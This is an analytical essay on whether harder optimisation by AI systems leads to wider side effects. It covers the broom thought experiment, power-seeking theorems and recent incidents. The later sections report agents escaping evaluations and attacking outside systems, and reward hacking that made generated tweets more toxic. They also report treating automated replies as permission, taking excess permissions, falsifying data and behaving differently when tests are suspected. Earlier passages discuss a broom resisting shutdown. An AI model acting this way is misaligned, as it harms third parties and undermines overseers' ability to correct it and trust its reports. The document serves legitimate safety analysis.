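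It can also store them in its memory. The standard example in physics is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that guards a small door between two halves of a box of gas. It opens the door for molecules coming from the left and shuts it against those coming from the right, until all the gas is on the right. A molecule found there may have started on either side, and the gas no longer shows which, so the demon's memory must record where each molecule started. Once that memory is full, the demon can sort no more gas.

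Finally, the agent can use information that it already has. Suppose eight switches are in random positions and the agent's memory holds a copy of those positions. The switches and the memory each have 8 bits of entropy, but together they also have only 8 bits, because each determines the other. The agent uses its copy to turn every switch down. The switches now have no entropy and the memory still has 8 bits, so the total hasn't changed. However, the memory is no longer correlated with the switches, so the agent can't use it to do this again.

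An agent needs less memory to record a state that follows a pattern. If 1,000 switches alternate between up and down, the agent only has to remember a short rule, whereas random positions would take about 1,000 bits. In principle, an agent can also compress patterned waste heat before releasing it, as long as the heat hasn't yet mixed with its surroundings, because thermalisation destroys the pattern.

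The minimum cost in heat is tiny. For a machine that reuses its memory and returns to the same physical entropy after each cycle, Takahashi and Hayashi derive the limit

$$Q \ge k_B T \ln 2 \times \Delta I$$

where $Q$ is the heat released, $\Delta I$ is the number of bits the machine learns about its environment, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

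If each of the archivist's 20,000 bits required learning one bit at this minimum energy, the total would be less than $10^{-16}$ joules. A 500-watt air conditioner running for the century would use about 1.6 trillion joules, so nearly all the heat comes from the method of preservation. An archivist who planned better might store the letters in a dry salt mine and need no air conditioner.

Even the minimum heat an agent must release fails as a measure if the agent receives supplies from outside, such as blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine with blank memory can copy any number of bits into it while releasing as little heat as we like. The heat is released instead by whoever prepared the memory, so someone who measured only the machine's heat could conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

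So waste heat does not physically have to rise in step with optimisation strength. A stronger optimiser may produce less heat than a weaker one for the same result by finding a more efficient method. It may also produce much more, if every extra letter it saves or degree of precision it gains serves its goal.

Resisting thermalisation can itself require very far-reaching effects. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that is told to disturb as little as possible and builds a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer change the weather. From then on, its actions would add almost nothing to $S$, even though it would be controlling a planet's atmosphere.

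## Why harder optimisation might reach further

No physical law requires a stronger optimiser to change more of the world, so any link must come from the agent's reasons for acting. Three arguments for a link start from the agent's doubt about whether it has succeeded, what its goal leaves out, and the usefulness of resources and options for almost any goal.

### Doubt that never quite disappears

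Suppose that filling the cauldron leaves it full tomorrow with probability 0.999, and that flooding the workshop as well raises this to 0.99999. The argument from residual doubt then runs as follows:

1. The broom chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and nothing else counts.
3. No plan makes success certain.
4. Flooding the workshop makes success slightly more probable than any other plan the broom has found.
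5. The broom therefore floods the workshop.

In 100,000 workshops, careful brooms would leave about 100 cauldrons empty and flooding brooms would leave one. Flooding fills about 99 more cauldrons and ruins 100,000 rooms, but the broom's objective counts only cauldrons. MIRI gives other reasons the broom might keep fetching water, such as a possible leak or a chance that "full" means slightly above the brim.

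The broom keeps going despite its modest goal, because as long as it is uncertain of success, it has a use for spare resources. Strength matters because of the fourth premise, as a weak broom either never thinks of a flood or cannot carry enough water to cause one.

A cost on flooding changes the result. If a flood subtracts $c$ from the broom's utility, the broom floods the room only if

$$0.99999 - c > 0.999$$

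so any cost above 0.00099 keeps the floor dry. Mickey's own utility function subtracts 10, about 10,000 times more than necessary. But someone has to think of floods before putting a price on them. A broom with this penalty might instead brick up the workshop door, so that nobody can knock the cauldron over.

Designers can penalise an agent's effort without listing possible disasters. Suppose the broom's first safeguard leaves a 1 in 10 chance of failure, and each further safeguard divides that chance by ten. The $n$th safeguard then adds $9 \times 10^{-n}$ to the probability of success. If the penalty is 0.0001 per safeguard, the broom stops after four. A more efficient broom, with a penalty only a hundredth as large, stops after six. Under an effort penalty, a more capable agent therefore does only a little more.

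This works only if effort is a good guide to damage, and often it isn't. For example, leaving a tap running takes less effort than carrying buckets of water but can do more damage.

A better search may also find a plan with fewer side effects. Suppose a stronger broom thinks of a close-fitting lid, which leaves the cauldron empty 5 times in a million, compared with 10 times for the flood. If the broom can do only one of these, it chooses the lid and the floor stays dry. If it can do both, and together they fail once in 10 million, it fits the lid and also floods the room. But the lid reduces the value of the flood from 0.00099 to 0.0000049. A penalty of 0.00001 on wet floors would now prevent the flood, about a hundredth of what the weaker broom required. With even a small penalty on change, the stronger optimiser can therefore change less than the weaker one.

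Time limits help somewhat. If the goal concerns only whether the cauldron is full at one o'clock today, the broom has no reason to guard against evaporation next week or to pursue slow plans such as buying the water company. But it still has a reason to do anything that helps before one o'clock, and the water it spills will remain on the floor after the deadline.

Another proposal is to limit how sure the broom tries to be. In the forum thread *only optimize to 95*, a reader of Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* asks what would go wrong if Mickey wanted the broom to be only 95 per cent sure that the cauldron was full. One reply takes this as a target of exactly 95 per cent. The broom might then destroy everything around the cauldron and install a device that ruins the cauldron with a probability of just under 5 per cent, so that nothing else could change its estimate.

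The reader had meant at least 95 per cent, and suggested two ways to make this precise. In the first, the broom acts only if acting would make success at least 95 per cent probable and doing nothing would not. In the second, the broom maximises expected utility, and its utility is 1 if success is at least 95 per cent probable at a set moment.

The second version reintroduces uncertainty, because the broom can't be certain that its estimate will be above 95 per cent at the set moment, and a flood makes that more probable. The first version avoids this problem but requires a definition of "doing nothing". As the reader noted, it also rules out a gentle action that raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent. Yet it allows the flood, which passes the 95 per cent test just as a bucket does.

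Limiting a system's overall goal doesn't guarantee that its parts will be limited too. MIRI notes that a subprocess may maximise something open-ended, such as the efficient use of memory.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and the second is the weakest. An agent that cares even slightly about the rest of the room will stop changing it at some point, which depends on how much the agent minds further changes compared with what it could still gain from them.

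### What the goal leaves out

An agent that has almost certainly succeeded might keep going because of residual doubt. A different argument applies to goals that can never be completed, such as making as much money as possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Stuart Russell's remark that optimisers often push variables left out of their objective to extremes.

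In the model, a state $s$ of the world consists of $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each one. The attributes compete for resources, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has its own minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then increases the proxy's value step by step for as long as it can.

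Their first theorem is that if the robot's world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the robot could improve the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

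In one possible course of this example, revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. For simplicity, the two attributes in each pair stay equal.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

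Optimising the proxy helps at first, up to the middle row, which is the best state possible. After that, each gain in the proxy is worth less than the loss it causes in the omitted attributes. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 2 from the omitted attributes.

The system's goal mentioned neither diversity nor well-being, but the system still steered both, pushing each towards a particular value. This is more worrying than merely disturbing them, which could have raised them as easily as lowered them.

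Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers every incomplete proxy at once. It gives conditions under which the robot eventually makes the person worse off than any level of utility $u$ that we choose. The main condition is that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact for every $u$. Loosely, this means that if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. The other condition is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

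A simpler set of conditions is enough to make these sets compact. It uses the "sensitivity" of each attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

which is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on attribute $i$. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must eventually approach zero. The utilities of the attributes must simply add up, and so must the resources they use. Finally, raising an attribute by one unit must always use at least some fixed minimum of resources.

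The harm can disappear when these conditions fail. If all four attributes of the recommender start at 3, utility starts at 12. The system still ends at 14.14, which is now an improvement, because the omitted attributes started low. Or suppose two attributes each yield one unit of utility per unit of resources, however much of each there is. A robot that maximises the first and eliminates the second then changes the world a great deal but leaves the person's total utility unchanged.

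The assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources is also strong. A program that searches for prime numbers has no use for most of the water in the world's lakes. The model leaves out attributes that help one another. For example, a restaurant that aims only at profit may keep its kitchen clean, because customers would stop coming if it didn't.

Even within the model, the person can prevent the harm. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, a suitable proxy can only help, although this means protecting things that nobody has listed. The person can also revise the proxy as the robot works. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might immediately destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The person's only safe choice is then to switch the robot off at the start.

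Suppose instead that the robot never wastes resources and that the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Each short stretch of optimisation then makes the person better off. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until the middle row, where all four attributes have equal sensitivity and the designers should stop. They can do so only if the system changes things slowly enough for them to react and does not prevent them from changing its goal.

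A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but afterwards the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the designers mistakenly add a reward of $M/20$ for every step in the intermediate state. If the agent can reach the goal only once every 100 steps, the goal reward averages $M/100$ per step, so the agent gets more reward by never leaving the intermediate state.

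A small error in the reward has made the agent abandon its task, but the agent does not necessarily change more of the world as a result. An agent stuck in a waiting room affects very little, whereas one that keeps accumulating money may affect many people.

### Resources and options

People with very different goals seek money because it helps them achieve those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

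Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state $s$ of a Markov decision process, with discount factor $\gamma$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return under $R$ that the agent could get from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, so it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

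Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. With ten such states, POWER is 10/11. If the agent can stay in its present state but can visit a second one only on alternate steps, its POWER is about 0.61 when $\gamma$ is 0.5. The second state still adds to the agent's POWER, but less than it would if the agent could stay there.

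The researchers then compare actions. Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and entering a building with four rooms, where it can stay in any of them forever. We assign five different rewards to shutdown and the four rooms, and give the agent a discount factor close to 1, so that its final destination matters most. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards. In 96 of them the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the agent enters the building. It shuts down in the other 24.

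The general theorem replaces rooms with sets of possible futures. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then for most reward functions the first action leads to a state with at least as much POWER as the second does. If the agent can also reach these futures only through these two actions, the first action tends to be optimal too. "Most" means that, whichever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of reassigning them to states favour the first action as favour the second.

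The theorem compares an optimal agent's actions with each other, not a strong optimiser with a weak one. A later extension also covers satisficers. Like empowerment, POWER measures what an agent could do, not what it has changed. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which would connect options to effects. They make no claim about when large AI systems might plausibly seek power.

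The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is serious. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

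Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. Yet he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. An agent with several goals does not have to sacrifice all its other goals to gain resources.

He makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support the catastrophic claim. One is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking power from humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even remove options, because an agent might then have fewer others to interact with.

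A second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can keep agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or sensible agents would see that its states are all much the same. In the second case, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

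The third objection is that the share of reassigned rewards favouring an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. That depends on which values the agent's training is likely to produce. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most reassignments of its values would lead it to do something else. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible reassignments put a crime at the top, but he is no more likely to commit one.

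A defender of the argument can answer the Dreamland objection without counting states. A broom that wants a full cauldron has no use for shutdown or for a million ways of counting sheep, because both take it away from the workshop. It has a reason to keep working because the cauldron is there. MIRI makes the same point about Mickey's attempt to stop the broom. If the broom expects shutdown to leave the cauldron empty, it has an incentive to prevent shutdown, and a more capable broom is more likely to find a way.

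Simple attempts to remove this incentive create new problems. If the broom also earns utility for stopping when Mickey presses a button, it has a reason to influence whether he presses it. Designers can adjust the utilities so that the broom is indifferent to whether he presses it. But the broom then plans as though nobody will ever press the button, and would approve an update that deleted the button's code.

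The third objection is harder to answer because doing so requires evidence about training. Thorstad mentions a follow-up by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár on power-seeking in trained agents, but expects many of his remarks to apply to extensions of the original theorem. He also doubts that training will make large mistakes about values. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as literally as the broom does. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave over a long task, since a system can describe good conduct without following it.

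Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the one needed here. An agent could reach much further than its task requires without threatening humanity, for example by taking over every computer in a university to finish one calculation. His arguments do not rule this out. They do show that an agent may find resources useful and still decide not to acquire them, because doing so would conflict too much with its other values.

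### Strong optimisers that stay narrow

The best chess programs can beat any human player, yet they affect little beyond the game.

*Two senses of “optimizer”*, a post on an AI safety forum, explains why such cases are possible. In one sense, an optimiser is something that solves a computational problem, such as a program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule under a set of constraints. In the other, it is something that pushes its environment in a particular direction, as people do. Something can be an optimiser in either sense without being one in the other. If someone connects the scheduling program to a robot in an arbitrary way, its solutions will probably not steer the robot towards any particular outcome. A simple learning agent can reliably push its environment in one direction by looking up stored action values in a table, with no internal search for solutions.

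The post criticises a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that seems to switch from one sense to the other. Bostrom imagines a powerful tool that plans its own search for an answer and begins by acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt it. The post accepts that such a tool might organise its calculations very well, but sees no reason why it would start acting on its surroundings. A computer that solves problems quickly might be a better solver than one that also tries to stop people from turning it off.

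One commenter replied that every solver is also the second kind of optimiser, because it runs on a physical machine and must rearrange matter to produce an answer. Another answered that a machine inevitably changes its surroundings, but optimises them only if it systematically brings about a certain state. For example, a chess computer warms the room, but it does not choose its moves to reach a particular temperature.

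Other commenters described how a solver might begin to steer. One imagined a system that tries to find the program that will give it an answer soonest. One candidate program might send electricity through the computer in a pattern that produces radio signals, connect to a nearby network, steal money and buy faster hardware. If the system correctly predicts that this would be quickest, it will run that program. The commenter suggested scoring programs with a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of the actual time they take, so that the system would gain nothing from the extra hardware.

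Training might also turn one kind into the other, since gradient descent, for example, can change a solver from outside even if the solver doesn't aim to change. These routes show that a boxed solver can affect the world outside its box, but not that a better solver must affect it more. The size of the effect depends largely on what the solver's designers reward and what it knows about the world.

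Keeping the system from acting may not be enough, however, if people act on its answers. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, describes a language model that has no lasting goals, no memory between uses and no wish to affect anything. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by the next day, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has it write code for each one and runs all the code.

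The user in the story doesn't run the program. If someone did, it might crash or place a few unwanted orders. In the worst case, its many copies would begin to coordinate, improve one another and pursue paperclips as a single system. According to the essay, none of this requires a model that wants to become an agent, because a very good answer to an open-ended question is sometimes to build one.

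The story describes a possibility and gives no estimate of how likely it is. For the program to grow, several things have to go right, and someone has to run the code. This last requirement offers less protection now that many coding tools run what they write without asking about each step.

Another reason a chess engine is safe is that it can only output chess moves, however well it plays, and no legal move contains a plan for acquiring computers. MIRI makes a similar distinction. It says that people already know how to use a powerful mathematical optimiser to prove theorems or mine bitcoin, but not how to use one safely to choose plans for the physical world, even for a modest goal.

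Some researchers doubt that more capable systems can stay narrow in this way. They argue that an AI able to do original research must choose actions for their results and find ways around new obstacles, so it will push the world hard towards whatever it is trying to achieve. Others reply that a system able to pursue a goal well in any setting might not pursue the same goal in every setting, or use all its ability on any goal.

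A counter-argument is that such mixed behaviour is unstable. A scientist who abandons her experiment whenever someone offers her cake will get less done, and may decide to break the habit. An AI with long-term projects might likewise remove whatever interrupts them. But this is an argument for consistency, and an agent can consistently hold back. A scientist who works carefully until six and then always goes home has no inner conflict, even though she could do more research by staying all night. The language models in the block-stacking tests also used less of their ability in some settings than in others. How long such restraint would last in a much more capable system is an open question.

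Taken together, the arguments and these counterexamples suggest that harder optimisation leads to further reach only under certain conditions:

- The goal depends on the world outside the system.
- The system, or someone who follows its advice, can affect that world in many ways.
- The goal puts little or no cost on the changes made along the way.

Modifying the chess engine shows what each condition adds. Suppose its goal is now to win a tournament held in a real hall, rather than to find the best move in a given position. An opponent who hasn't slept is easier to beat, so keeping him awake would serve the engine's goal. If the engine can still only choose moves, it can do little to keep him awake except prolong the games. If it also has an email account and a budget, it can book a noisy party for the room next to his. A stronger engine is more likely to find this plan and to predict correctly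 whether it would work.

Finally, suppose the engine loses a little utility whenever it interferes with anyone away from the board. It then books the party only if the increase in its chance of winning outweighs that loss. Against a player it already beats 999 times in 1,000, even a party that guaranteed a win would add only 0.001 to that chance, and a stronger engine would gain even less.

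## Evidence from existing AI systems

The cleanest test of these conditions would vary only how hard one AI system optimises, keeping its goal, abilities and permissions fixed. A few experiments come close, but most of the recent evidence compares different models or describes a single incident, which makes it harder to interpret.

In 2024 Bostock calculated an optimisation score and a related impact score for small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, after tuning them by reinforcement learning. Any correlation between two such scores needs care, because arithmetic alone can produce one. Suppose a model's outputs earn a reward 10 per cent of the time before tuning and 90 per cent afterwards. If we measure impact by KL divergence, the data-processing inequality implies that the outputs have moved by at least

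$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 2.5 \text{ bits}$$

At 99 per cent success, the minimum departure from the model's untuned behaviour rises to 3.2 bits. A model that does better at its task must therefore change more, at least in this minimal sense. We also need to know how much it changes beyond the minimum, and whether those changes affect anything outside its goal.

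### Feedback as extra optimisation

A language model can optimise harder without new training if it keeps seeing the results of its earlier attempts. Pan's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes experiments on this with models from 2024 and earlier. He calls the harmful outcome "in-context reward hacking", which occurs when both the model's performance on its assigned goal and some harmful side effect increase between the start and end of a run. Because the model itself stays the same, changing the number of feedback rounds is a fairly direct way to vary how hard it optimises.

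In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations, aiming to make them engaging. After each attempt, GPT-3.5 stood in for the audience and chose between the new tweet and the previous one, and the winner became the starting point for the next attempt. Over about ten rounds, the tweets became more engaging according to GPT-3.5 and more toxic according to Perspective, a widely used classifier of abusive language. In a similar run in which GPT-3.5 wrote the tweets, a plain announcement of British prime minister Liz Truss's resignation was rewritten to call her a "Lamented Loser".

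The model was not instructed to be rude, but rudeness increased engagement, so repeated selection pushed toxicity up. Selection therefore steered a variable that the goal left out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender. Average toxicity stayed between about 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical late tweet was still far from abusive. The study also used a model to judge engagement, and real readers might have preferred different tweets.

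A second pair of experiments gave language models everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, with simulated software tools, and made some of the tools return errors. In one run, GPT-3.5 had to send someone $332 but found too little money in the account. It tried to add $1,000 and got another error, then looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking.

Pan tested four agents: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with two sets of instructions. He split each run with three errors into four segments, one before the first error and one after each error, and had GPT-4 rate the worst violation in each segment from 0 to 3. For all four agents, violations tended to become more severe after more errors.

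The evidence that the agents also became more successful is weaker than it looks, because a rising line on the helpfulness graph shows little by itself. The graph plots the total score of all tasks with at most a given number of errors. Since no score is negative, this total cannot fall as the permitted number of errors rises. The graph does show that the agents completed some tasks despite errors.

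Another possible explanation for the violations is that the later steps of a task are riskier than the earlier ones, with or without errors. A further test partly rules this out, since GPT-3.5 committed more violations when errors were more likely. But an error also removes an option. An agent that can no longer pay from the right account may use the wrong one because it is the only way left to finish, even if it is trying no harder than before.

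When Pan repeated the Twitter experiment with the small, medium and large versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, both engagement and toxicity increased with model size. He suggests that larger models follow instructions better and so exploit gaps in those instructions more fully. Asking GPT-4 for tweets that were "not toxic" reduced the effect but did not remove it. Competing for engagement made four GPT-4 agents more toxic as well as more engaging.

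The dissertation also compares agents that optimise with agents that do not. Its Machiavelli benchmark consists of 134 text-based adventure games in which the player earns points for achievements. Agents trained to maximise their score behaved less ethically, showed less concern for other characters' well-being and sought more power than agents that chose at random. The two kinds of agent differ widely in optimisation strength, but not all of the harm was a side effect, because some achievements directly require harm, including one for killing a particular character. Simple measures, such as telling a language model to behave ethically, made the agents less harmful without much loss of performance.

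Pihlakas and colleagues report a different kind of failure, runaway maximising, in which a language model keeps increasing a quantity that it only had to hold at a certain level. This resembles the broom that keeps fetching water, but the cause may be different. The broom keeps going because more water serves its goal. A model that overshoots its target does worse by the stated goal, and a stronger optimiser of that goal would have stopped, so the model may have misunderstood the task or started pursuing something simpler.

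These experiments used old models and mostly simulated environments. Pan notes that similar feedback loops later contributed to misbehaviour in deployed products, including xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By 2026 developers were giving agents tasks that took hours, access to real software and sometimes an internet connection, and the side effects extended beyond rude tweets.

### Agents that left their tests

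In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal security evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes difficult problems from ExploitGym as central to the incident. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which a model must exploit software flaws to capture a hidden "flag".

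The goal in such a problem is only to capture one flag, yet the agents' actions reached another company's systems. If they attacked Hugging Face because they expected the attack to help them with their problems, then Hugging Face was like the hotel room in the chess example, a place that isn't mentioned in the goal but that the agent can use.

A single incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. The agents may have influenced one another, since OpenAI used its observations of the incident to design tests of how agents with separate tasks find each other and coordinate. There is also no comparison group of weaker agents, or of the same agents making less effort.

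Claude models have also attacked real organisations during security tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says it found four such incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Such an attack does damage well outside the agent's task, though the agent may have behaved just as its testers wanted, with only the connection at fault. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access and found no other incidents of similar severity.

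The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. During this work, some of the agents persisted in unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. According to the programmer Simon Willison, most of the reported incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

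Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. He is right that the setting mattered, since no agent can attack a website it cannot reach. But all seven models had permissive conditions, and most of the incidents came from Mythos 5. Internet access does not explain why it made so many more attacks than the others.

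SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI explains this sort of behaviour as the agent persistently pursuing the objective it was given. That fits the argument that obstacles push a determined agent towards less acceptable methods. It does not show that a more determined agent would have gone further, because that would require comparing agents that differ in persistence.

### Astra and Sol

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol allow such a comparison, although they differ in more than persistence. AISI gave OpenAI's models hard security problems in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the simulated tools' responses, so nothing real was at risk. AISI recorded how often each model attacked a target outside the test by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack).

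Help Net Security reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, the older Sol in 6.3 per cent and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. At first sight, stronger models reached further.

The wording of the instructions made a larger difference than the choice of model. In a separate count from AISI's tests, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. That edit reduced the rate thirtyfold, whereas the gap between Astra and Sol is less than fivefold. The phrase "despite being told not to" in Help Net Security's headline fits those 2 runs much better than the other 60.

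Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An employee given the same reply might claim to have been authorised. The test therefore measures partly how far a model goes and partly how readily it treats an unclear reply as permission.

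The headline rates count only completed attacks, so they also depend on ability. Suppose both models attempted an attack in every run, and each attack required five successful steps in a row. Astra would complete about 29 per cent of its attacks if it succeeded at each step 78 per cent of the time, and Sol would complete about 6.3 per cent if it succeeded at each step 57.5 per cent of the time. Skill alone could therefore explain the whole difference, even if both models were equally willing to attack.

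Astra is certainly more skilled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on long security scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. In AISI's hardest simulated company network, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But skill is probably not the full explanation. AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, including steps that fall short of a completed attack, such as deceiving developers.

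### Evidence that stronger models can stay in scope

OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. In one, it gave models extremely hard security problems and placed a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. Getting that copy was about as difficult as solving one of the easier problems. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately.

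Astra is the better hacker of the two, so lack of ability cannot explain its result. Its 1.3 per cent success rate also does not suggest that it had an easy honest alternative. It had a strong incentive to go outside its task but did not do so.

Similar differences appeared in ordinary office work. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, web browsers, sales software and similar applications. The instructions were ambiguous, which made mistakes likely, but every task could be completed safely. The table gives the share of runs with an outcome such as a leak of private data or an unauthorised purchase. "Confirmation policy" means written instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

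| Model | Any bad outcome, no policy | Any bad outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transaction, no policy | Unauthorised transaction, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The models are listed in order of their scores on a benchmark for clinical work, a rough guide to general ability. Within the GPT-5.6 family, side effects do not rise or fall steadily with ability, as the middle model, Terra, did best. This differs from the Claude 3 results, where toxicity grew with size. Astra's much lower rate is probably due in good part to its training. OpenAI trained it specifically to be careful with consequential actions and penalised unauthorised ones, which in effect penalised some of the changes it made while pursuing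 a task.

The policy helped Sol much more than it helped Astra. Sol caused fewer than half as many bad outcomes with written rules about when to ask as without them, though its abilities were unchanged. Astra had less room to improve and did slightly worse with the policy in a few categories.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models, and had Astra and Sol each write the final turn. An automatic monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Both rates are below 0.15 per cent, although one turn per task gives the models little opportunity to take a long chain of actions.

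One of Astra's flagged actions is close to what we would expect if arguments about power-seeking are right. A user asked for an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the user's chat, code and task-tracking accounts, and turned off the requirement to approve each action. The job needed only some of these permissions, but having all of them made the helper less likely to get stuck. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, though it received fewer flags overall.

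One reason to discount these results is that OpenAI designed the tests and sells the model. Another is that the monitor judged behaviour partly from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. The monitor may therefore have flagged Astra less often because it misbehaved less or because its misbehaviour was harder to detect.

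Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In the replayed tasks, its reasoning showed such suspicion 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Excluding every task in which either model voiced suspicion slightly widened Astra's advantage, from 53 to 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the evaluation was short and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

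Suspicion has the opposite effect on the AISI results. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt, AISI's test exaggerates what it would do on the real internet. The Claude incidents suggest that this is little reassurance, since an agent can wrongly believe that it is in a simulation.

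### What the comparisons cannot separate

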